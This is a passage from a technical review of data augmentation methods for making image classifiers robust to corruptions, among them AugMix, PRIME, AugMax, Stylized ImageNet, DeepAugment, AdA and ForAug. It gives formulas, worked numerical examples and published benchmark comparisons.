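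The substitute was itself a problem, because the best magnitude depends on the size of the network and the dataset. On CIFAR-100, a narrow WideResNet did best with one operation at magnitude 2, while one five times as wide did best with two operations at magnitude 14. The best magnitude also grew with the number of training images, even though small datasets usually need stronger regularisation. Cubuk and colleagues suggest that strong alterations may leave too little usable signal when there are few images. On ImageNet, RandAugment matched AutoAugment with ResNet-50 and beat it with EfficientNet-B7, a larger convolutional network, by 85.0% to 84.4%.

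Some operations are more useful than others. On CIFAR-10, adding rotation to a random selection of the others raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while adding posterizing lowered it by 0.3.

Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, removed the last two settings. For each image, their method picks one operation and one of 31 magnitudes uniformly at random. The next table gives their estimates of how much compute the search takes, as a multiple of one training run, along with published clean accuracies in percent.

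| Method | Settings to find | Search cost | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | Operations, probabilities, magnitudes | 40–800 | 82.9 | 77.6 |
| RandAugment | N and M | 4–80 | 83.3 | 77.6 |
| TrivialAugment | None | 0 | 84.3 | 78.1 |

The ImageNet column overstates TrivialAugment's advantage. Müller and Hutter's baseline reached 77.2%, so their gain was 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for AutoAugment over its weaker baseline. They also ran the methods in one codebase, which is a fairer test, although they could not reproduce all of RandAugment's published scores. On CIFAR-100, AutoAugment reached 82.9%, RandAugment 83.1%, and TrivialAugment 83.5% with RandAugment's range of magnitudes. On CIFAR-10, they tried all 90 combinations of RandAugment's settings with a smaller WideResNet. The best combination reached 96.4%, while TrivialAugment averaged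 96.6% without a search.

The 84.3% in the table comes from a wider range of magnitudes, with rotations up to 135 degrees instead of 30 and shifts of up to 32 pixels. A CIFAR image is only 32 pixels wide, so about 7% of the draws push more than half of the picture out of the frame. Many of those labels must be doubtful, yet average clean accuracy rose. One reason may be that most draws are milder. When Müller and Hutter applied every operation at the maximum of the narrower range, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 83.5% to 83.0%. On house numbers, accuracy was about 98.1% with either range, but this average could hide new confusions between 6 and 9. Even though the method has no settings, users still need to check the list of operations against their classes.

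These figures are all for clean images. The RandAugment paper leaves robustness as an open question, and the main TrivialAugment experiments do not include corrupted images. However, researchers compared several of these methods under corruption in one setting in 2025.

### How AugMix builds an image

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix for corruption robustness. Because a long chain of operations can take an image too far from the original, it runs several short chains side by side and averages the results. By default it works as follows:

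1. The program draws three weights from a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1. This makes every set of three non-negative numbers that add up to 1 equally likely.
2. For each of three chains, it draws three operations at random, then decides at random whether to use only the first, the first two or all three. It applies them in order to the original image, with a new random magnitude for each operation that has one.
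3. It multiplies each chain's output by that chain's weight and adds the three pictures pixel by pixel.
4. It draws a number m from a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. It then blends the sum with the original image.

In symbols, with cᵢ(x) for the output of chain i,

$$x_{\text{aug}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x),\qquad x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}.$$

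Take a single pixel with the value 100, on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose that the chains turn it into 160, 40 and 100 and that their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\times160+0.3\times40+0.2\times100=112,$$

and blending with m = 0.4 gives

$$0.4\times100+0.6\times112=107.2.$$

Two of the chains changed the pixel by 60, but its final value differs from the original by only 7.2. The change never exceeds 1 − m times the largest change made by any chain, so the limit here was 36. The original image supplies half of the blend on average. This protects the label, although a small m can leave a heavily altered picture.

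Unlike Mixup, AugMix combines versions of a single photograph, so the label needs no blending.

### The Jensen–Shannon consistency loss

The program builds two such images from each training image, with separate random draws. The classifier then makes three predictions: p₁ for the original and p₂ and p₃ for the altered versions. All three should be nearly the same if the operations left the object recognisable. AugMix penalises disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It first averages the predictions and then measures how far each one lies from the average:

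$$M=\tfrac13(p_1+p_2+p_3),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_{k}p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and k runs over the classes. The complete loss is

$$\ell(p_1,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_1;p_2;p_3),$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

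Suppose that there are two classes and the predictions are (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average is (0.7, 0.3). The first prediction contributes

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}\approx0.116,$$

the second contributes 0 because it equals the average, and the third contributes

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx0.087.$$

A third of the sum is about 0.068 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The value is zero when the three predictions are identical and at most ln 3, or about 1.1, so one badly distorted image cannot dominate a batch.

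The penalty of 0.068 is multiplied by λ, which is large in practice. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used a variant of the method and mostly set λ to 10 on small images. That would raise the penalty in the example to 0.68, compared with a cross-entropy on the original image of only 0.105 if the first class is correct. When they lowered λ to 1, the accuracy of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10-C fell from 90.7% to 88.9%.

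The label y appears only in the cross-entropy term, which uses the clean image. The two altered versions affect training through the penalty, which pushes the network towards similar predictions for all three images. It does so even if an operation has destroyed the object, so the method still relies on a weaker form of the label-preservation assumption.

The loss needs three forward passes per training image, one for the original and one for each of two altered versions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using only one altered version worked less well and that adding a third helped little. Three passes could nearly triple the training time, but Wang and colleagues measured an increase of only 36% for ResNet-18, from 2,669 seconds per ImageNet epoch with standard augmentation to 3,622 with AugMix. Loading and preparing the images probably took much of the time in both cases.

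### What each part contributes

In 2019, AugMix reduced mCE on ImageNet from 80.6 to 68.4 and clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Longer training may explain part of the improvement, particularly in clean error, because AugMix used 180 epochs while most of the other networks in the comparison apparently used a shorter standard schedule.

Hendrycks and colleagues switched parts of the method on and off to separate their effects. The table shows the average error (%) of a WideResNet on corrupted images.

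| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Random operations, no mixing | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| Random operations with consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains, no consistency loss | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| AugMix (mixed chains and consistency loss) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

Random operations account for most of the improvement, lowering the error by almost ten points on each dataset. Mixing lowers it by another four or five points, and the consistency loss by two to four. An engineer without the compute for three forward passes can therefore leave out the consistency loss and keep most of the gain on small images. Adding Mixup to the full method raises the error on CIFAR-10-C to 13.3%.

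On ImageNet, random operations without mixing only lowered the mCE to 76.1, so most of the improvement depended on mixing and the consistency loss, and possibly on longer training. AutoAugment's searched policy did better there than random operations, with an mCE of 72.7. On the CIFAR sets, however, its errors were 23.9% and 49.6%, about six or seven points worse than those of random operations. This may be partly because Hendrycks and colleagues had removed some of the operations that the search relied on, including colour and brightness. On CIFAR-10, the search had selected those two most often, along with equalize and autocontrast.

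AugMix reduced average calibration error on CIFAR-10-C from 23.0% to 8.5%, compared with 17.4% for AutoAugment and 11.9% for adversarial training. The improvement held for all four networks, although their error with AugMix ranged from 5.2% to 11.7%. When Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, calibration on ImageNet-C stayed roughly constant as severity increased. The consistency loss is a plausible cause, since it penalises a network that is confident on the clean image and unsure on an altered one, but the published calibration results do not separate its effect from that of the mixing.

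### Overlap with the test corruptions

AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout because these overlap or may overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They also used no noise or blur. The remaining operations include rotating, shearing, shifting, posterizing, solarizing, equalizing and autocontrast. Equalizing and autocontrast spread out an image's brightness values, so they also change its contrast.

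Mixing can produce effects that the names of the operations don't suggest. If two chains shift a photograph by different amounts, their average is a double exposure, which is a crude form of motion blur. The corruption errors of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C fit this explanation.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 79 | 84 | 80 | 79 |
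| Random operations, no mixing | 70 | 82 | 81 | 75 |
| AugMix | 65 | 66 | 66 | 58 |

Without mixing, the same operations barely changed the errors for motion and zoom blur. AugMix reduced both by at least 14 points, and its largest gain was on contrast. AugMix adds a consistency loss along with the mixing, which may have contributed to these gains. Hendrycks and colleagues followed the benchmark's rules, but some AugMix images probably look much like the test images.

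### PRIME

*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaced the library of familiar operations with three families of random transformations. In each family, the parameter σ controls the strength of the change and K controls its smoothness or detail. Within these limits, *PRIME* uses the maximum-entropy distribution, which favours no particular change over another.

The frequency transformation applies a random filter to the image. Each new pixel is the old pixel plus a weighted sum of the pixels in a small square around it, using random weights that are the same everywhere in the image. Depending on the weights, this can blur the image, exaggerate its edges or change its contrast.

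The spatial transformation moves each point of the image by a smooth random displacement. For a point with coordinates (r₁, r₂) between 0 and 1, the displacement is

$$\tau'(r)=\sum_{i^2+j^2\le K^2}\beta_{i,j}\,\sin(\pi i r_1)\sin(\pi j r_2),$$

where the random coefficients β have a variance of σ²/(i² + j²). Broad waves are therefore stronger than fine ones, so the picture bends without tearing. All the sines are zero at the border, which stays in place.

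The colour transformation changes each colour value v, also between 0 and 1, according to the value itself:

$$\gamma(v)=v+\sum_{n=0}^{K}\beta_n\sin(\pi n v).$$

With only the term n = 1 and a coefficient of 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 becomes 0.6, while 0 and 1 stay the same. PRIME uses terms up to about n = 500. At n = 250 with the same coefficient, 0.500 stays the same but 0.502 becomes 0.402, so two neighbouring pixels that looked identical become clearly different and a smooth area looks grainy.

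The program combines the transformations much as AugMix does. Each chain applies several random steps, and each step is either one of the three transformations, with σ drawn from a range, or no change. The program then averages the chains and the original image using Dirichlet weights. Modas and colleagues set the ranges by eye, choosing the strongest distortion that left the object recognisable.

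They tested each family separately on ImageNet-100, without the consistency loss. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy in percent.

| Transformations | Clean images | All corruptions | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Frequency | 87.3 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 |
| Spatial | 87.0 | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
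| Colour | 86.9 | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 |
| All three | 87.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 |

The frequency family is the most useful on its own and the only one that helps much against weather corruptions. The colour family raised accuracy on noisy images by 40 points, even though Modas and colleagues never explicitly added noise. With the consistency loss, the complete method reached 71.6% accuracy on corrupted images, but its clean accuracy fell further, to 85.9%.

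The next table compares the accuracy of the two methods, again in percent. Both use the consistency loss, except that PRIME leaves it out on the full ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clean: AugMix | Clean: PRIME | Corrupted: AugMix | Corrupted: PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
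| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 48.3 | 55.0 |

PRIME's advantage is small on CIFAR-10 and large on bigger photographs. On the full ImageNet, its mCE is 57.5, against 65.3 for AugMix. That AugMix network was downloaded from another group, so differences in the training recipe may affect the comparison.

Modas and colleagues also measured how closely the training images resemble the test corruptions. They made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For every corrupted copy of a photograph, they found the closest altered version, measuring distance in the internal representation of a separately trained network. The average distance, in thousandths, was 25.4 for the clean photographs, 17.5 for AugMix and 7.7 for PRIME. Without mixing, it was 20.6 for AugMix and 10.6 for PRIME, so mixing brings the training images closer to the test corruptions in both methods.

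They suggest that this similarity may explain PRIME's higher scores. The scores may therefore be a poor guide to other kinds of corruption. Modas and colleagues cite work in which augmentation methods did worse on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Later tests of AugMix used ImageNet-C-bar for this reason.

Modas and colleagues varied the strength of the transformations by multiplying every σ by a common factor, then retrained. As the factor increased from low values, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, until robust accuracy peaked at a factor of about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet-100. Beyond the peak, both declined slightly. The original strength, chosen by eye and equivalent to a factor of 1, was therefore about right for ImageNet-100 but about five times too high for CIFAR-10. A factor chosen this way depends on the test corruptions, so an engineer would need to tune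 it on other corruptions.

Training with PRIME takes 1.27 times as long as standard training on ImageNet-100, compared with 1.20 for AugMix. Engineers can generate the altered images before training. With four stored versions of each image and the same number of training steps, accuracy under corruption was 88.8% on CIFAR-10 and 67.2% on ImageNet-100, compared with 89.3% and 68.8% when new versions were generated throughout training. Stored versions are a reasonable choice when processing images during training is the bottleneck and disk space is plentiful.

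### AugMax

AugMix often produces images that the network already classifies easily. AugMax keeps the random choice of operations but searches for the mixture that gives the highest loss, which makes it an instance of the min-max objective:

$$m^*,w^*=\arg\max_{m,\,w}\ \ell\big(f(x_{\text{mix}}(m,w)),\,y\big),\qquad 0\le m\le1,\quad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The search can follow the gradient because the pixels change smoothly with m and w. It starts from random values and takes up to ten small steps up the gradient, or five on ImageNet. In the pixel example, if the first chain's output is the hardest to classify, the search raises that chain's weight and lowers m, and the pixel moves from 107.2 towards 160. The hardest mixture can therefore undo much of the averaging that keeps AugMix images close to the original. The altered image also enters the cross-entropy term with the label y,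 which it does not do in AugMix.

Wang and colleagues found that AugMax alone was only marginally better than AugMix. They attribute this to the greater variety of the images, which makes the network's internal signals harder to normalise. Their remedy, DuBIN, changes the network so that half of the signals go through batch normalisation, which rescales them using statistics computed across the batch, separately for clean and altered images. The other half go through instance normalisation, which rescales each image's signals using only that image's statistics. The table gives a WideResNet's percentage accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over three runs.

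| Method and normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ordinary | 89.0 | 64.6 |
| AugMix, separate statistics | 89.1 | 64.1 |
| AugMax, separate statistics | 89.6 | 65.1 |
| AugMix, DuBIN | 89.7 | 65.0 |
| AugMax, DuBIN | 90.7 | 66.4 |

With the same normalisation, choosing the hardest mixture raises accuracy by between half a point and 1.4 points. DuBIN alone improves AugMix by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.5 on CIFAR-100-C, without any search. The larger gains that Wang and colleagues report, such as a rise from 89.1% to 92.1% for ResNeXt on CIFAR-10-C, come from both changes together.

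On ImageNet, the combination improved ResNet-18's mCE only from 83.1 to 82.6 and lowered clean accuracy from 68.1% to 67.6%. Each epoch took 45% longer than with AugMix, which is a lot of extra training time for so small a gain. AugMix itself lowered clean accuracy here from the 69.8% reached with standard augmentation, whereas it had raised clean accuracy for ResNet-50 in 2019. The smaller network and the shorter training of 90 epochs may both have contributed to this difference.

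When the search also covered magnitudes, such as the worst rotation angles and shifts, ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 56.6%, from 78.0% with standard augmentation, and its accuracy under corruption fell from 48.5% to 38.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to a lack of diversity. False labels, a risk in any worst-case search, are another likely cause.

### NoisyMix

*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) combines noisy augmentation with training that rewards stable predictions. It applies the augmentation to both the image and the features that the network computes from it. Noise in the features can represent disturbances that no simple change of pixels would produce. Erichson and colleagues report better robustness on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, and well-calibrated probabilities.

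NoisyMix scores 53.3% on the RobustBench leaderboard for ImageNet-C, 4.0 points above AugMix with the same network. In the evaluation by Modas and colleagues, PRIME scored 6.7 points above AugMix. Neither comparison separates the effect of the augmentation from that of the rest of the training recipe.

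## Changing texture and background with other images or networks

AugMix and PRIME make every altered image from the original photograph alone. Other methods add outside material, such as the style of a painting, the output of a second network, a fractal, or the background of a different photograph. Interest in these methods grew from evidence that convolutional networks recognise objects largely by texture. Noise, blur and compression usually change an object's texture more than its outline, so a network that relied on shape should be more robust.

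### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 everyday categories, and kept only those that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly. A style-transfer program combined these into 1,280 cue-conflict images. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

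The score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Shape matches made up 95.9% of these answers for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. In a control experiment, people told to ignore the shape and answer by texture still showed a substantial preference for shape.

### Style transfer and Stylized ImageNet

To make texture useless as a clue, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. They used adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), a fast style-transfer method that Huang and Belongie published in 2017. An encoder network turns the photograph and the painting into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly a visual pattern appears at each position. AdaIN then gives each of the photograph's maps the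 mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's map:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(F_c,F_s)=\sigma(F_s)\,\frac{F_c-\mu(F_c)}{\sigma(F_c)}+\mu(F_s).$$

Here F_c is a map of the photograph (the content) and F_s is the matching map of the painting (the style). A decoder network turns the new maps back into a picture.

Suppose one feature map has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for the photograph, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 for the painting. A value of 6 in the photograph's map is one standard deviation above its mean, so it becomes 11, which is one standard deviation above the painting's mean. The map is still strongest in the same places, which tends to preserve outlines, but its overall strength and contrast now match the painting's.

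The method needs a trained encoder and decoder and a large set of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues used 79,434 paintings and stylised each ImageNet photograph once, producing a second dataset of the same size.

To check that stylisation had removed the useful texture, they used a network that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top-5 accuracy was 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised images. An unrestricted ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% to 79.0%, which suggests that stylisation also makes some objects hard to recognise. Stylised images are most likely to no longer match their labels when classes differ mainly in texture or colour, as with fabrics.

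The next table shows what the stylised images did for ResNet-50.

| Training images | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 39.8 | 77.3 |
| Both | 25.4 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 23.3 | 73.8 |

Stylised images helped only when combined with ordinary ones. Training on both lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruption types, with large reductions for noise and pixelation, but slightly raised it for zoom blur and brightness. Further training on ordinary photographs restored accuracy on clean images but erased more than half of the robustness gain. The jointly trained network started from one already trained on ImageNet, so the extra training may explain part of its improvement.

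In the 2019 AugMix experiments, stylised images gave almost the same benefit but a larger loss of clean accuracy. They lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 7.3 points, to 73.3, but raised its clean error by 3.3 points, to 27.2%. Adding them to AugMix lowered the mCE by 3.5 points, to 64.9 in the paper's table (64.1 in its text), and raised clean error by 2.8 points, to 25.2%.

### Does shape bias cause the gain?

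After training on stylised images alone, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81% of the cue-conflict answers, up from 22%. Geirhos and colleagues credit the gain in robustness to this shift, but their results only partly support that explanation. The network with the 81% shape bias had a slightly worse mCE than the ordinary one, and without the scaling, both networks have an average error of about 61% on corrupted images. Corruption raised the shape-biased network's error by about 21 points, compared with 37 for the ordinary network, but the shape-biased network had a much higher error on clean images. AlexNet also fits the explanation poorly, since it chose shapes about twice as often as the ordinary ResNet-50 but makes far more mistakes on corrupted images.

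Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the explanation directly by strengthening shape bias without stylisation. They extracted edge maps, which are line drawings without texture, from photographs of 20 ImageNet classes, and trained a ResNet-18 first on the edge maps and then on edge maps and photographs together. This network classified 155 of 400 cue-conflict images by shape, compared with 144 for a network trained with stylised images and 63 for one trained only on photographs.

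Stylised images improved robustness considerably, while edge maps had no consistent benefit. If shape bias caused robustness, edge maps should have worked about as well. Mummadi and colleagues then applied painting styles to the edge maps, which produced the strongest shape bias. Averaging these stylised edge maps with the original photographs gave the best robustness but greatly reduced the shape bias. They conclude that stylisation works because it is a strong and varied augmentation, and that shape bias is a by-product. The experiments used 20 classes and one small network, so the size of these effects may not carry over to the full ImageNet, but the edge-map result still shows that more shape bias does not guarantee more robustness.

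They also took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used corrupted images to adjust only the scale and shift parameters of its normalisation layers. This made the network considerably more robust to corruption. It had apparently already learned features that withstand corruption but gave them little weight.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) criticises the cue-conflict test because the "texture" in its images includes colour and parts of outlines, and fills the background as well as the object. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

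Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, so the training caused much of this weakness.

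These percentages are not a fair ranking of the cues, because the manipulations differ in strength. By the study's measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. The experiment still makes it doubtful that standard networks depend on texture alone. An engineer should therefore judge stylisation by its effect on corrupted images and disregard the shape-bias score.

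### DeepAugment

If the benefit comes from varied training images, a second network can provide them without any paintings. DeepAugment, introduced by Hendrycks et al. in 2020, uses two image-to-image networks, which take an image as input and return an image. EDSR was trained to sharpen low-resolution images, and CAE was trained to compress and restore images.

DeepAugment passes each photograph through a network that normally returns a picture much like the original, but it first damages the network at random. It may set some parameters to zero, reverse their signs, rescale them or apply random filters to them. It may also reorder or rescale the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for the image. The output shows the same scene with unusual colours, smears or grainy patterns, and it keeps the original label.

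The damaged networks can process the whole training set in advance, so training the classifier requires storage for the extra images but no second network. But someone has to write the distortions by hand for each network (17 operations for EDSR and 9 for CAE) and keep them mild enough that the object stays recognisable.

### AdA

AdversarialAugment, or AdA, searches for harmful distortions and needs no handwritten list. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, apply the min-max objective to the parameters φ of an image-to-image network c. For each photograph x with the label y, the search looks for a change δ to these parameters that solves

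$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } i.$$

The number ν limits the change in each layer relative to the size of that layer's parameters. With ν = 0.015, for example, the change can be at most 1.5% as long as the original parameter vector. For each training image, the program does the following:

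1. It starts from a small random change to the parameters of c.
2. It takes several steps up the gradient of the classifier's loss, ten on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. After each step, it shrinks the change in any layer that has exceeded the limit.
3. It passes the photograph through the altered network.
4. It compares the result with the original using structural similarity, a formula based on local brightness, contrast and structure. If the two differ too much, it blends the result with the original until the difference is acceptable.
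5. It trains the classifier on the final image with the original label.

The limit on δ and the similarity check both help keep the label correct, but neither can confirm that it still is. The label-smoothing study found that image-similarity formulas do not reliably indicate whether people can still recognise an object.

Calian and colleagues also trained AugMix and DeepAugment classifiers with the same code, and every classifier is a ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy on clean images and error on corrupted ones, which is a plain average for CIFAR-10-C and the mCE for ImageNet-C. AdA uses EDSR on CIFAR-10 and four image-to-image networks on ImageNet.

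| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C, error (%) | ImageNet, clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2 | 29.4 | 74.9 | 82.4 |
| AugMix | 96.1 | 12.3 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| DeepAugment | 92.6 | 11.9 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| AdA | 93.4 | 15.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.4 | 8.0 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| All three | 94.9 | 7.8 | 69.3 | 62.9 |

The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, which makes the gains over it look larger than they should. In other work, smaller networks with standard augmentation reach about 95% clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifiers were trained on images reduced to 128 × 128 pixels to save time, which probably contributes to their high mCE values. For comparison, Calian and colleagues cite an mCE of 53.6 for the published combination of AugMix and DeepAugment.

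On its own, AdA was less robust than DeepAugment on both datasets, despite its compute-heavy search. Adding it to the other two methods lowered the error by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it lowered mCE by about seven points, but clean accuracy fell to 69.3%. Combining DeepAugment with an AdA that used only EDSR gave an mCE of 65.6 and 73.6% clean accuracy, which is probably a better balance for most uses.

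The choice of image-to-image network matters too. On CIFAR-10, AdA with CAE reached only 75.2% clean accuracy. Calian and colleagues suspect that CAE removes too much fine detail from images only 32 pixels wide. The engineer should therefore look at each candidate network's output on the actual images before training.

AdA needs several forward and backward passes through both networks for every training image. It also stores a separate set of parameter changes for each image, which limited Calian and colleagues to searching for one ImageNet distortion at a time on each processor. DeepAugment needs a single pass, which the engineer can run in advance.

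Calian and colleagues prove that, for idealised versions of both methods in a two-class problem, the expected error under corruption tends to zero as the training set grows. The proof assumes that the training distortions cover the test corruptions and never change the correct label, and neither assumption is safe in practice. When they searched for changes to EDSR and CAE that would reproduce the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, they matched most types fairly well, but not brightness and snow. Because these networks can approximate most of the benchmark's corruptions, a good CIFAR-10-C score is weaker evidence of robustness to corruptions that the networks cannot produce.

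### PixMix and IPMix

PixMix, which Hendrycks and other co-authors introduced in 2021, blends photographs with fractals and with abstract patterns generated from the internal features of neural networks. It works as follows:

1. The program starts with either the photograph or a version altered by a simple operation.
2. It picks a second picture, which is either another altered version of the photograph or one from the pattern collection.
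3. It combines the two pixel by pixel, by weighted addition or by multiplication.
4. It repeats the second and third steps a random number of times, up to a small maximum, and may skip them altogether.

Adding a weighted fractal to a photograph resembles Mixup, but the fractal belongs to none of the classes, so the photograph keeps its full label. The experiment by Mummadi and colleagues supports the general idea of mixing photographs with other kinds of pictures, since their most robust networks also trained on averages of the two.

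IPMix, from 2023, extends this approach to three levels. It alters the whole image with simple operations, mixes patches of it with other pictures, and mixes individual pixels, again without changing the label.

Both methods need a collection of patterns but no second network during training. The label can become wrong when the pattern has a high weight or when repeated mixing hides the object, and small or faint objects disappear first. Using ordinary photographs instead of patterns could also make the label ambiguous, because a photograph might contain a recognisable object from another class.

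### How ForAug builds an image

Style transfer and damaged networks leave the object where it was, in its usual surroundings. A classifier can therefore still learn to recognise a cow by the meadow. Nauen and colleagues designed ForAug to break this link, along with the tendency of objects in ImageNet to appear in the centre and at a typical size. The first four steps run once, before training:

1. A segmentation program receives the class name with a broader term, such as "sorrel" with "horse", and outlines the object. Using increasingly general terms, it produces up to three candidate outlines per photograph.
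2. For each candidate, the program cuts out the object, and an inpainting network fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. It scores each candidate with the formula below and keeps the best one.
4. The program discards backgrounds that are at least 80% inpainted, which removes about a tenth of them.
5. During training, it picks a background at random, resizes the object and pastes it at a random position with slightly blurred edges.
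6. Some of the time, it uses the original photograph instead, with a probability that grows as training proceeds. It then applies the usual augmentations to the result.

The score is

$$\log \bar P_{\text{object}}+\log\big(1-\bar P_{\text{background}}\big)+2\log\big(1-|r-0.1|\big).$$

The first two terms use the average probability that six trained classifiers give to the correct class, once for the cut-out object and once for the filled background. If an outline misses a horse's legs, for instance, the classifiers may still recognise a horse in the background, which lowers the score. The last term favours objects whose share of the picture, r, is close to a tenth.

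When Nauen and colleagues used a simpler procedure, pasting objects onto unaltered photographs, a small vision transformer reached only 31.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.1% without any pasting. Varying the object's size raised accuracy to 43.0%, and removing the original objects from the backgrounds raised it to 68.7%. Accuracy exceeded 79.1% only after they mixed in original photographs, which raised it to 81.2%. Minor refinements brought it to 81.4%.

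### ForAug's results by model size

The table shows the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of vision transformers of three sizes without and with ForAug, averaged over three runs. The basic pipeline consists of random cropping, flipping and colour changes. 3-Augment uses greyscale, solarizing and blur.

| Other augmentation | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 71.9 → 75.7 | 69.5 → 75.5 | 68.3 → 73.1 |
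| RandAugment | 76.3 → 78.0 | 75.5 → 77.8 | 74.7 → 78.0 |
| 3-Augment and CutMix | 79.1 → 81.4 | 77.6 → 81.1 | 75.3 → 79.8 |
| Basic, Mixup and CutMix | 79.8 → 79.8 | 78.6 → 81.6 | 78.1 → 81.0 |
| RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix | 80.1 → 80.0 | 81.9 → 81.9 | 79.3 → 82.4 |

ForAug raised accuracy by up to six points with the basic pipeline. With the strongest pipeline, only the large model improved, and the size of its gain is uncertain because its baseline had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. Convolutional networks gained less, half a point for ResNet-50 and one point for ResNet-101.

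Nauen and colleagues attribute the missing gains to saturated capacity. A small model may have too few parameters to fit the images that a strong pipeline already produces, in which case more variety doesn't help. Large models are more prone to memorising their training images. The baselines fit this explanation, since without ForAug the large transformer is less accurate than the small one in every row.

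But capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because the small transformer reached 81.4% with 3-Augment, CutMix and ForAug, compared with 80% with the strongest pipeline. The two recipes also used different optimisers and learning rates. An engineer can look for saturation by comparing accuracy on augmented training images with accuracy on clean validation images. If the model still does poorly on its training images late in training, adding ForAug is unlikely to help.

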